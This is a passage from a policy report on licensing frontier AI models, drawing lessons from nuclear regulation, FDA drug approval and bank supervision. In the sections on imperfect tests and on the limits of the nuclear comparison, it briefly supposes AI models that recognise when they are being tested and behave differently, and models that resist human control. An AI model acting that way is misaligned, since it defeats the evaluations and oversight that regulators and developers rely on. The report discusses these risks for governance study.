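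Supporters of licensing can reply that developers must show that their models are safe, which gives them a strong reason to pay for better ways of doing so. But if no developer can make a convincing case, a strict authority would in effect ban new frontier models, and a lenient one would approve models without knowing whether they were safe. Officials can more easily show that a model lacks a dangerous ability than that it will never misuse one, so licensing decisions will have stronger evidence behind them while models remain too weak to cause a catastrophe.

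### What imperfect tests would do

Suppose an authority receives 200 applications over several years and ten of the models are dangerous. Its tests catch 90% of the dangerous models but also flag 10% of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous models | Safe models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority holds the model | 9 | 19 | 28 |
| Authority approves the model | 1 | 171 | 172 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

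The authority holds back 28 models, only nine of which are dangerous. The tests are still useful, because they cut the share of dangerous models from one in 20 among those submitted to one in 172 among those approved.

The authority could retest the 28 models it held. If the second test were as accurate as the first and its errors were unrelated, the authority would still hold about eight of the nine dangerous models and only two of the 19 safe ones. Developers of safe models would benefit greatly, but about two dangerous models would reach the market instead of one. If the dangerous models could recognise tests, and the first round caught only half of them, five would pass, and the authority would still hold 19 safe ones. Nobody knows the tests' error rates for frontier models, or how many of those models are dangerous.

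### The cost of waiting

If the authority held each of the 19 safe models for three months, their developers would lose 57 months of sales between them. Customers would lose too, including hospitals and banks that could have used a better model to find holes in their own security. Americans for Prosperity's *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI* argued more broadly in 2023 that licences would add compliance costs, slow innovation and help China catch up.

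Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm it prevents. In the example, the authority stops nine dangerous models but also delays 19 safe ones. This is worthwhile if the average dangerous model would do more than about twice as much harm as the average delay. If only one of the 200 models were dangerous, it would have to do about 22 times as much harm as the average delay. Someone who expects a bad release to cause a few costly data breaches may therefore oppose a licence that someone worried about a pandemic would support, even if they agree on how accurate the tests are.

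Congress could shorten the delay by setting a firm deadline for the review and letting officials begin work during training. Companies plan large runs well in advance, so reviewing the plan need not add much time. Conditional approval also helps, because a developer can start selling to some customers while testing continues. A year-long review would be much harder to defend, since developers now release new versions every few months. Developers sometimes choose to slow down themselves. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning in 2026 to improve safety.

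### Models that companies keep for themselves

A release licence would not cover a model that its developer never releases. Anthropic disclosed in its August report an internal model, Model 2, which it rated slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5 and had no plans to sell. Mills reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees thought these unreleased models could not be released safely, and some wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates.

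Internal use can still harm outsiders. Mills links unreleased models to the break-in at Hugging Face, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A company could also use a powerful model to build its successor. If developers needed a licence only for release, a cautious authority might make the problem worse by giving them a reason to keep their best models in-house, where fewer outsiders would notice a fault.

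Companies examine some of these models themselves. Anthropic's report describes a review before internal deployment. But *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by the campaigner Nathan Calvin that the company's "frontier compliance framework", a document separate from its main safety policy, contains nothing binding on internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

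The obvious remedy is to require permission for internal deployment too. Developers could fairly object that they cannot finish a safety case before anyone uses the model, because they must run it to discover whether it is dangerous. The authority could therefore grant permission in stages. A small team would first test the model on isolated computers, and the company would need approval before giving it to other staff or connecting it to systems that train other models. Outside scrutiny at that point has some precedent. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they used internally for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A licensing law would also have to apply to companies that refused.

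### Open-weight and foreign models

With an open-weight model, the authority has only one chance to decide, because nobody can recall released copies. Users can also remove many safeguards by retraining the model. Officials would have to test the model without its safeguards and after a skilled user has tried to make it more dangerous. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could face an easier test, because it can block users and repair faults later.

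Supporters of open models object that this would in effect ban publishing the most capable ones, leaving researchers and small companies dependent on a few large suppliers. A high threshold would protect most open models, but the objection is strong for those at the frontier. The authority could first let a developer offer such a model through the developer's own servers, then allow publication if months of use revealed no serious danger.

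Foreign models are harder to control. A national licence can stop companies from selling or hosting unapproved ones inside the country, but it cannot easily stop someone from downloading the weights from a foreign website. American export rules would not help, because they restrict what leaves the country. If a foreign developer published an equally capable model while Alder waited for approval, the licence would have delayed Alder without keeping the ability away from criminals.

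Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that licensing only postpones the spread of a capability is strongest when foreign developers are close behind. Supporters of licensing can answer that even a delay of a few months helps if the authority uses it well. Tests of the first model that can find a new kind of security flaw would show banks and utilities what to repair before similar models became freely available. This benefit depends on officials sharing what they learn, and it shrinks as unlicensed developers catch up with licensed ones.

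Licensing chips would cover more developers than licensing releases, because foreign developers also need advanced hardware. But a country that does not make or export the chips has little influence over who gets them, and a country that does can lose that influence if buyers find another supplier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* therefore combines national rules with an international agency and a treaty modelled on those for nuclear technology.

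## What does nuclear regulation show about licensing a dangerous technology?

In 2023, Senator Graham compared AI licensing to the licensing of nuclear power, which the United States has done since the 1950s. In those decades, Congress has broken up one nuclear regulator because its duties conflicted, and a president has ordered its successor to rewrite its rules.

### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

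The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the job of both encouraging the new industry and regulating its safety. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*, the AEC tried to protect the public "without imposing excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry". The same commissioners therefore answered to Congress for the industry's growth and also decided whether each plant was safe enough to build.

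The conflict became hard to ignore in a dispute over emergency core cooling, the system that floods a reactor with water if a main pipe breaks. Small-scale tests around 1970 suggested the water might not reach the fuel. At public hearings that began in 1972, critics showed that some government experts doubted the AEC's safety criteria and that managers had discouraged them from speaking out.

The Nixon administration wanted to split the Atomic Energy Commission for a different reason. After the 1973 oil embargo, it hoped that a separate licensing agency would approve plants faster. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 satisfied both groups. It made the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975, responsible for safety, and gave research and promotion to a body that later became part of the Department of Energy.

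Like the AEC, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, CAISI and the EU AI Office combine scrutiny of AI with support for it. This matters less for CAISI while it only gives advice. If Congress let it refuse licences, it would face the same conflict between the two roles that the AEC did.

The NRC has up to five commissioners, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for five-year terms. No more than three can belong to the same party. The commissioners write the rules, issue orders and settle legal disputes, while an executive director runs the staff.

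### How the NRC licenses a reactor

Under the older licensing route, a power company first applies for a construction permit with a preliminary safety analysis, then applies for an operating licence when the plant is nearly complete. Construction can start before engineers have settled every detail, but the company may spend billions before it learns whether it can run the plant. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially, largely because state and local officials refused to help plan an evacuation.

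In 1989 the NRC added a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation. Before loading fuel, the company must pass the inspections and tests set out in the licence, to show that the finished plant matches the approved design. This route would suit AI badly, because a developer cannot specify a model's abilities before training it. Separate permits for training and release would be closer to the two-step route and would carry the same risk, since a developer could pay to train a model and then be refused permission to release it.

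On either route, the applicant works through a list of possible accidents and calculates whether the fuel would stay cool and the building would contain the radiation. NRC staff check the calculations, often with their own computer models, and write a safety evaluation. The legal standard is "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", so the applicant does not have to show that an accident is impossible. An independent panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, has traditionally also reviewed the case.

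The law requires a hearing on every construction permit, even if nobody objects. Neighbours and campaigners can also ask for a contested hearing if they identify a specific fault in the application. Contested hearings often took years, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).

NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to certify its design so that power companies could cite the approval in their own applications. NuScale said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work on the application, which ran to about 12,000 pages. NRC staff accepted the application for review in March 2017 and finished their technical review in August 2020, but the NRC didn't formally certify the design until 2023. Later that year, NuScale and its first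 customer cancelled their project after its estimated cost reached $9.3 billion. The earlier review helped a more powerful version of the design win approval in May 2025, after less than two years.

The NRC keeps inspecting plants after they open. According to the NRC, it has kept at least two resident inspectors at each plant since the late 1970s. They visit the control room, watch the operators work and read their logbooks. An inspector can normally stay at one plant for no more than seven years, which limits how close they become to the people they inspect. The NRC also licenses the individual operators.

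Most of the money for this comes from the companies. The figures below are from NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*.

| | 2026 budget | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $971.5 million | $892.3 million |
| Full-time posts | 2,802 | 2,606 |
| Recovered from fees | $818.9 million (84%) | $756.2 million (85%) |
| Work on operating reactors | $411.6 million, 1,380 posts | $373.5 million, 1,276 posts |
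| Work on new reactors | $90.7 million, 317 posts | $87.2 million, 306 posts |

The NRC spends about $4.3 million a year and has 14 or 15 staff posts for each of the 95 operating power reactors in the United States, although these figures include some work on research reactors. CAISI's appropriation is about 1% of the NRC's budget.

Applicants pay the NRC by the hour for reviews. In 2025 the standard rate was $318, and each operating reactor also paid an annual fee of more than $5 million. Hourly billing spares taxpayers the cost, but applicants pay for every extra question, whether or not the answer makes the plant safer. The NRC has proposed fixed caps on some fees.

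Frontier developers could afford similar fees. If CAISI had IFP's proposed budget of $84 million and recovered 84% of it from ten companies, each would pay about $7 million a year on average. But fees alone would not make CAISI independent of Congress, which still sets the NRC's budget each year.

### What changed after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Because of misleading instrument readings, the operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. The containment building held in most of the radiation.

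The Three Mile Island accident grew out of a small fault and a human mistake, while safety analysts had concentrated on large pipe breaks. A milder version had happened 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the same kind of valve stuck open and the operators also cut back the cooling water. Some engineers saw the danger, but no clear warning reached the staff at Three Mile Island.

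A presidential commission led by John Kemeny concluded that the industry and the NRC had come to equate following the rules with being safe. The NRC then required better operator training, clearer control rooms and emergency plans for the surrounding area. It also set up an office to study incident reports from all plants, and made more use of probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely combinations of small failures are to cause a disaster.

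The power companies founded their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in the same year. INPO's teams, which include engineers on loan from other companies, visit each plant about every two years and give it a confidential grade. Chief executives see how their plants compare with others, and the industry's mutual insurer takes the grades into account.

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that INPO worked because every company knew that an accident at one plant could close all the others. American reactors became more reliable, going from less than 60% of their maximum output around 1980 to about 90% in most years since 2000. NRC rules and new owners also contributed to the improvement.

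INPO still needed a regulator's backing. Its inspectors had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant because operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a scathing assessment to the company's leaders, and top executives left.

Like nuclear operators, AI developers have an interest in one another's safety, since a disaster at one could bring strict rules for all of them. But AI developers compete for the same customers, whereas most nuclear operators in 1979 were local monopolies that lost little by showing one another how to run a plant better.

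### Did licensing make reactors safe or unaffordable?

The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that regulation had roughly quadrupled the cost of a nuclear plant, after inflation. According to Cohen, new requirements during the 1970s increased the steel in a plant of a given size by 41% and the length of piping by 50%. The rules often changed during construction, so workers had to redo finished work while the company paid interest on its loans.

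*Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) gave this view some support. It compared reactors in seven countries and found that American costs rose steeply, especially for plants still under construction at the time of Three Mile Island. South Korean costs fell, so rising costs are not inherent in the technology. But South Korea built similar designs repeatedly with experienced crews, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of regulation. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler replied in 2017 that the comparison left out interest during construction, which hid much of the cost of delay.

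*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates and colleagues, 2020) breaks down American construction costs item by item and provides the most detailed evidence that regulation was not the only cause of their rise. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as engineering and supervision, rather than from the reactor's hardware. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that rise. But NRC rules still contributed to the soft costs, because some supervision and paperwork exists to satisfy them.

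The recent expansion of the Vogtle plant in Georgia suggests that getting a licence can be a small part of a nuclear project's delays and cost overruns. In 2012, after just under four years of review, the NRC granted a combined licence for two new reactors. The second reactor started commercial operation in 2024, and the total cost reached about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate. The builders had started with an incomplete design and little recent experience. Halving the licensing time would have saved only a small share of the overrun.

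No member of the public is known to have died from radiation released by an American commercial reactor. That is a good safety record, though it does not show how many of the rules were necessary. Licensing can also cause deaths when it prevents construction, because utilities burn coal or gas instead. Kharecha and Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide. If regulation deterred even a modest number of reactors, it may have done more harm than the accidents it prevented would have.

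Changing the rules midway through a project is harder to defend than licensing itself. The NRC partly acknowledged this problem in 1985, when it adopted a stricter "backfit rule". Before imposing a new requirement on an existing plant, the agency must now usually show that the requirement would bring a substantial safety benefit and that the benefit justifies the cost. An AI authority could adopt a similar rule for models already on sale, including the NRC rule's exception for urgent dangers.

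### The American reforms of 2024 to 2026

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 with large majorities from both parties. The act cut the hourly fee the NRC charges developers of advanced reactors by more than half, required faster reviews and gave the NRC new powers over hiring and pay. It also required the NRC to change its mission statement, which now includes "enabling" the use of nuclear energy as well as protecting the public.

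On 23 May 2025 President Trump went further with Executive Order 14300. It gave the NRC 18 months to decide on new reactors and 12 months to decide whether existing ones may keep running, as POWER Magazine reported. It also required the NRC to rewrite its regulations by 23 November 2026. Three weeks after signing the order, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, by email.

*How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that Department of Energy officials then joined a committee that steers the reforms, and that the White House began reviewing draft rules before the public could see them. Three current officials said anonymously that the NRC now made major decisions only with the consent of the department or the White House. A White House spokesperson replied that regulation had "stifled" nuclear energy for decades. Ho Nieh, whom Trump made chairman in January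 2026, has insisted that the agency is still autonomous and that "independence does not mean isolation" (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*).

Political control has not always made the agency faster. Camacho reported that commissioners were ready in May 2025 to publish a draft rule on fusion machines, but that the draft was still under White House review in February 2026.

In May, the NRC (2026) reported that in the order's first year it had issued a construction permit for TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming, the first for a commercial advanced reactor in decades, and renewed the licences of 18 existing reactors. One renewal had taken less than 12 months, a record. The NRC had also finished Part 53, a new licensing route for reactors of any type.

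In July the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). The same month it proposed relying on fixed thresholds instead of the principle that companies must keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". Its October rule on contested hearings should end most cases in about a year, mainly by running hearings alongside the staff's technical review. In November the NRC narrowed the safety committee's work to new or especially important questions (Newsroom America, 2026, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*).

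Another new rule partly reverses the split of 1974. If the Department of Energy or the Department of War has already authorised a demonstration reactor of the same design, applicants to the NRC can now rely on that authorisation. The NRC still makes the final decision, and ignoring years of another department's test data would be wasteful. But the Department of Energy exists partly to promote nuclear power. In 2025 David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, testified that a Department of Energy official had spoken of the NRC "rubber-stamping" such approvals. Another person familiar with the meeting where the official spoke told Camacho that Wright had misrepresented the remark. The first few applications under the rule should show whether the NRC is willing to disagree with the other departments.

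The NRC is making these changes with fewer people. It had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement, according to *Nuclear Power*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. By July 2026 it had used its new powers under the ADVANCE Act only to pay $335,000 in bonuses to 18 employees. The 2027 budget request would cut another 196 posts, including 40 from the oversight of operating reactors. At a May 2026 hearing of the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, a supporter of the reforms said that more efficient procedures would let a smaller staff license reactors faster. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told lawmakers that staff were leaving at an unusually high rate, FedScoop reported.

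In September two senior Democrats, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, questioned whether anyone had assessed the combined effect of the changes. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under revision, and asked what evidence would persuade the NRC to restore a rule it had removed. This is a good question for any regulator that relaxes its rules, because weaker protection may not cause an accident for many years.

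Nobody can yet say whether the reforms will produce cheaper reactors. Reviews have become faster, but the NRC had started to speed up before the order. Six days after Trump signed it, the NRC approved NuScale's second design, which it had been reviewing since 2023. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that often criticises the industry, told Camacho that the overhaul is an experiment to test whether regulation was ever the main obstacle. Lyman thought cheap natural gas and a lack of finance mattered more.

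### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan kept nuclear promotion and regulation together for much longer than the United States did. Its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between the agency and the rest of the ministry.

In 2008 engineers at TEPCO, the company that ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, estimated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres. The plant's defences were designed for a maximum of 5.7 metres. TEPCO did not strengthen them and gave the regulator the estimate only a few days before 11 March 2011, when a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded the plant. Three reactors melted down. A commission of the Japanese parliament called the accident "manmade". It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and found that the regulators lacked the expertise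 to challenge the company.

In September 2012 Japan set up the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which has five commissioners and is attached to the environment ministry. The law restricts the authority's staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2014 the authority absorbed a technical organisation with several hundred specialists, which addressed its lack of expertise more directly than a new legal status could.

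The new authority required every reactor to meet stricter standards before restarting. By the end of 2025, companies had restarted 14 of the 54 reactors that Japan had before the disaster. In 2024 the authority rejected a restart for the first time, at the Tsuruga plant, because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor. Courts and local governments caused some of the other delays, and owners chose to close many older reactors. The stricter regulation also had a drawback, because Japan burned more imported gas and coal in the meantime.

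### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

The organisation of nuclear regulation carries over to AI better than its technical methods do. Nuclear engineers can calculate how quickly fuel heats up when the cooling fails, but nobody can work out from a frontier model's weights how it will behave in a new situation. Early nuclear regulators also lacked good estimates of the risk, so they relied on containment buildings, distance from cities and wide safety margins. An AI authority could likewise restrict who may use a model when tests are inconclusive. Safety margins are harder to copy, because an engineer can specify a pipe twice as strong as the calculations require, but there is no agreed scale for setting a similar margin on a model's honesty.

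AI is easier to test than a nuclear reactor in one respect, because officials can run a model thousands of times in a closed environment but cannot melt down a full-sized reactor to see what happens. However, unlike a reactor, a model may behave differently because someone is testing it.

The nuclear model of resident inspectors would be affordable for frontier AI, because the United States has fewer frontier developers than nuclear plants. Two inspectors at each of ten companies would cost about $9 million a year at IFP's rates. They could attend safety meetings, read incident logs and notice when a company quietly gave a new model to its staff. Unlike a reactor, however, a model can leave the site, and inspectors could not see what happened to it after someone copied or published its weights.

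The length of a review is a bigger problem. An American reactor's first licence lasts 40 years, and NuScale's technical review took about three and a half years, or roughly 9% of that. If a model stays at the frontier for six months, the same share of that period would be about 16 days. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, so useful work is possible in that time, but an old-style nuclear licensing hearing is not.

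Technical rules also become outdated. The NRC wrote its older regulations for reactors cooled by ordinary water, so companies with other designs had to ask for exemptions. Congress requested a more flexible route in 2019, and the NRC finished the resulting rule, Part 53, in March 2026, almost two years early. AI can change a great deal in that time. In March 2019, OpenAI's most advanced language model was GPT-2. Legislators would do better to put general duties in an AI statute and leave the technical tests to guidance that officials can revise within weeks.

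Nuclear regulators also benefit from control over materials. Enriching uranium takes specialised plants, and inspectors can weigh the product and detect its radiation. Model weights are harder to track because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, but they have many more harmless uses.

Expertise is perhaps the most important difference. The US government built the first reactors, owned all the country's reactor fuel until 1964 and trained many of the engineers who later worked for the industry or its regulator. Private companies developed frontier AI and still employ most of its experts. An AI authority would therefore start out closer to Japan's old regulator than to the NRC, even if its statute were excellent.

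### What the International Atomic Energy Agency can and cannot do

National regulators, not the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), license reactors. The agency, which governments founded in 1957, sets safety standards, but most of them are not binding. Its statute also requires it to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy, so it still combines promotion with oversight, as the AEC did.

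The International Atomic Energy Agency's strongest powers concern weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the agency's inspectors check it. The inspectors count and sample the material and install seals and cameras. They can often tell if some has gone missing, but they cannot force a government to let them in. The agency can report a country to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced that it was leaving the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

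An AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could check companies' declared training runs against the hardware in large data centres, but finding a secret copy of a model would be much harder than finding a missing stock of uranium. An AI treaty would also need different membership rules from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and does not require them to accept inspections. Exempting the leading AI countries in the same way would leave out the United States and China, where companies train nearly all frontier models.

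## What do drug approval and bank supervision show?

The NRC oversees fewer than a hundred large power reactors, which run for decades. Two other American systems make more frequent decisions about things that change faster. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve each new drug before a company may sell it. Bank regulators approve a bank once, then supervise it for as long as it operates.

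### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

In September 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The sedative was already popular in Europe. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer handling the application, kept declaring it incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. As FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* recounts, the company sent more material that it believed proved the drug was safe, but Kelsey insisted on scientifically reliable evidence. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which eventually affected thousands of babies.

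Thalidomide never went on sale in the United States. But about 20,000 American patients had taken it by 1962 in an unregulated clinical trial, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

In 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which ended automatic approval and gave the FDA more control over trials on people. They also required companies to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug works, as well as showing that it is safe, according to the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. Requiring proof that drugs work was an odd response to thalidomide, which did work as a sedative, but many other drugs didn't work. When the FDA re-examined the new drugs approved between 1938 and 1962, it found that about a third were ineffective. By 1984 it had completed 98% of that review, which involved hearings and court cases against manufacturers.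 If a legislature introduced AI licences, the regulator would have a similar backlog of models already in use.

OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer release a model if CAISI did not finish its review in time, which makes it closer to the 1938 drug law than to the 1962 one. Under the 1938 law, Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the market only because she could restart the review period.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

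A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the FDA its plan for human trials. The trials may begin after 30 days unless the agency stops them. In phase 1, researchers usually give the drug to between 20 and 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. In phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase 3 usually involves between 300 and 3,000 patients. Researchers typically assign them at random to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment, so that any large difference in results probably comes from the drug.

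The company then submits its results. FDA staff reanalyse the data and can inspect factories and trial sites. They approve the drug for particular uses or send the company a list of deficiencies.

Companies can ask the FDA to assess the design of an important trial before it starts. The agency aims to answer 90% of these requests within 45 days, according to slides from the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2025). Settling the design early makes it harder for a company to change its measure of success after seeing the results.

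### Fees in exchange for deadlines

By the early 1990s the FDA had a backlog of overdue applications. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies began to pay for reviews and the agency promised to meet deadlines. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

Fees paid for 7% of the FDA's drug review programme in 1993 and 78% in 2024, while the programme's total cost rose from $135 million to $1.78 billion. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists a fee of $4,600,753 for an application with clinical data in fiscal year 2027. At that rate, about 18 AI applications a year would pay for all of IFP's equipped CAISI. The FDA can waive the fee for a small company's first application, and an AI authority could do the same for start-ups.

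The FDA aims to decide 90% of standard applications for drugs with a new active ingredient within ten months of accepting them, and 90% of priority ones within six. It has met most of its review goals in recent years. A drug does not go on sale just because the FDA misses a deadline, but the agency still has a strong reason to be on time, because Congress must renew the fees every five years and officials negotiate the goals with the industry before each renewal.

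The FDA's current user-fee agreement with the drug industry expires in September 2027. Under the proposed replacement, the FDA could extend a review deadline once, by three months, while a company fixed problems that inspectors had found at its factory (Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026)). An AI authority would need a similar option when tests produced unexpected results.

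### Does caution or haste do more harm?

A drug regulator can approve a harmful product or keep a useful one from patients. The second mistake attracts less attention because nobody can identify the people the drug would have saved.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) tried to measure that loss. American companies introduced about 42 new chemical compounds a year between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman attributed the drop to the cost of complying with the 1962 law. He found that patients lost far more from missing out on effective drugs than they saved by no longer buying useless ones. The net effect was equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on drug purchases.

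McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) challenged the study in a comment of the same title. The estimate depends heavily on how many drugs would have appeared without the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas found in 1978 that the productivity of drug research had also fallen in Britain, though less steeply, so the law probably explains only part of the American decline. The FDA's finding that a third of the older drugs did not work also suggests that patients may have been wasting more money than Peltzman thought. His general point is still sound. According to *Peltzman Revisited*, for example, the accelerated approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits".

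The evidence that haste causes harm comes mostly from drugs approved close to a deadline. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, reported that these drugs were more likely to prove unsafe. The FDA found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter published corrected figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others. That is about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few disputed cases could change the result considerably. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings but said the FDA's records had omitted many too.

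A larger analysis by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), showed that decisions pile up just before deadlines and again linked time pressure to later safety problems. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant once they cleaned the data and allowed for other explanations. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the agency had an interest in the outcome, but the objection is reasonable. Officials may take longest over drugs with borderline evidence, and those drugs would then cluster near the deadline and cause more safety problems even if nobody had rushed.

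*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) partly avoids this difficulty. It finds that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays, and that the drugs approved in these surges are associated with more hospitalisations and deaths. Because the calendar has little to do with how risky a drug is, this is better evidence that rushing leads to mistakes.

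Faster review can be worthwhile overall even if some rushed approvals are mistakes. In 2005 Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs under the fee law brought benefits equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons caused a loss of 56,000 years at most. The balance could be worse for AI, because a dangerous model can also harm people who never use it.

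### What happens after approval

Even a large trial can miss a rare side effect, just as a long series of tests can miss a rare fault in a model. The FDA therefore collects reports about a drug from doctors, patients and manufacturers after approving it. It can add a "boxed warning", its most prominent safety notice, to the drug's label, and since 2007 it has also been able to order further studies.

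Full withdrawal is uncommon. AJMC reported on a study of 560 new drugs approved between 2001 and 2019 and followed through 2024. Nearly a quarter had at least one safety action after approval, but only 1.4% were withdrawn for safety reasons. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) found 26.7 new boxed warnings or withdrawals per 100 drugs approved after the fee law, up from 21.2 before it. Better monitoring could explain part of that increase.

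Removing a drug from the market can take years if the company resists. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011 on condition that the company confirm its benefit. The confirmatory trial failed in 2019, and FDA staff proposed withdrawing approval in 2020, but the agency did not do so until 2023. Critics have also accused the FDA of failing to make companies finish the studies it orders, an accusation the agency disputed (Mezher (2017), in *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies*). A conditional AI licence could have the same problems unless it expired automatically when the developer missed a condition.

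### How much of this suits AI?

AI regulators could follow drug approval in putting the burden of proof on the developer and gradually increasing the number of people exposed. Alder, the fictional developer, could offer a new model to a few hundred vetted users and then to several thousand, with officials checking the results before each expansion. It would also help to agree on the tests beforehand, because a developer that chooses benchmarks after seeing its scores can usually find some that look reassuring.

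Controlled trials work for some AI risks. Researchers can give one group of volunteers a model and another group only a search engine, then compare how well the two groups do on a laboratory task. But the volunteers may not resemble determined criminals, whereas patients in a drug trial broadly resemble the patients who will take the drug later. It is also unclear how a trial could test whether a model would resist human control in a situation that has never arisen.

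Drug approval also assumes that each product has a defined use. By 2024, the FDA had authorised more than 800 medical devices that use AI, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), but each has a medical purpose that officials can judge it against. *Certified Safe* supports an approval system for frontier models and recommends several steps for governments to take first.

Approval also raises the question of who pays when an approved product causes harm. *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?* estimates that protecting drug companies from lawsuits over activities the FDA regulates well could benefit consumers by $47.8 billion to $754.7 billion a year. That range is so wide that the estimate is a weak basis for giving licensed AI developers similar protection.

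### How regulators supervise a bank

A new bank needs a charter, or licence to operate, from a state or the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. The regulator examines the bank's business plan, managers and capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses). The charter covers the company, so the bank does not need a new one for every loan or type of account.

Supervision continues for as long as the bank operates. At the largest banks, some examiners work on the premises throughout the year. The Federal Reserve assigns a dedicated team to each bank with more than $100 billion in assets. The team meets managers, reads internal risk reports and examines the bank. It also takes part in "horizontal" examinations, in which examiners put the same questions to several banks at once.

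Examiners rate a bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on its capital, the quality of its loans and other assets, management, earnings, liquidity (its ability to meet withdrawals) and sensitivity to market changes. They also give it an overall rating. These ratings are confidential, and banks in satisfactory condition usually receive them every 12 to 18 months, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*.

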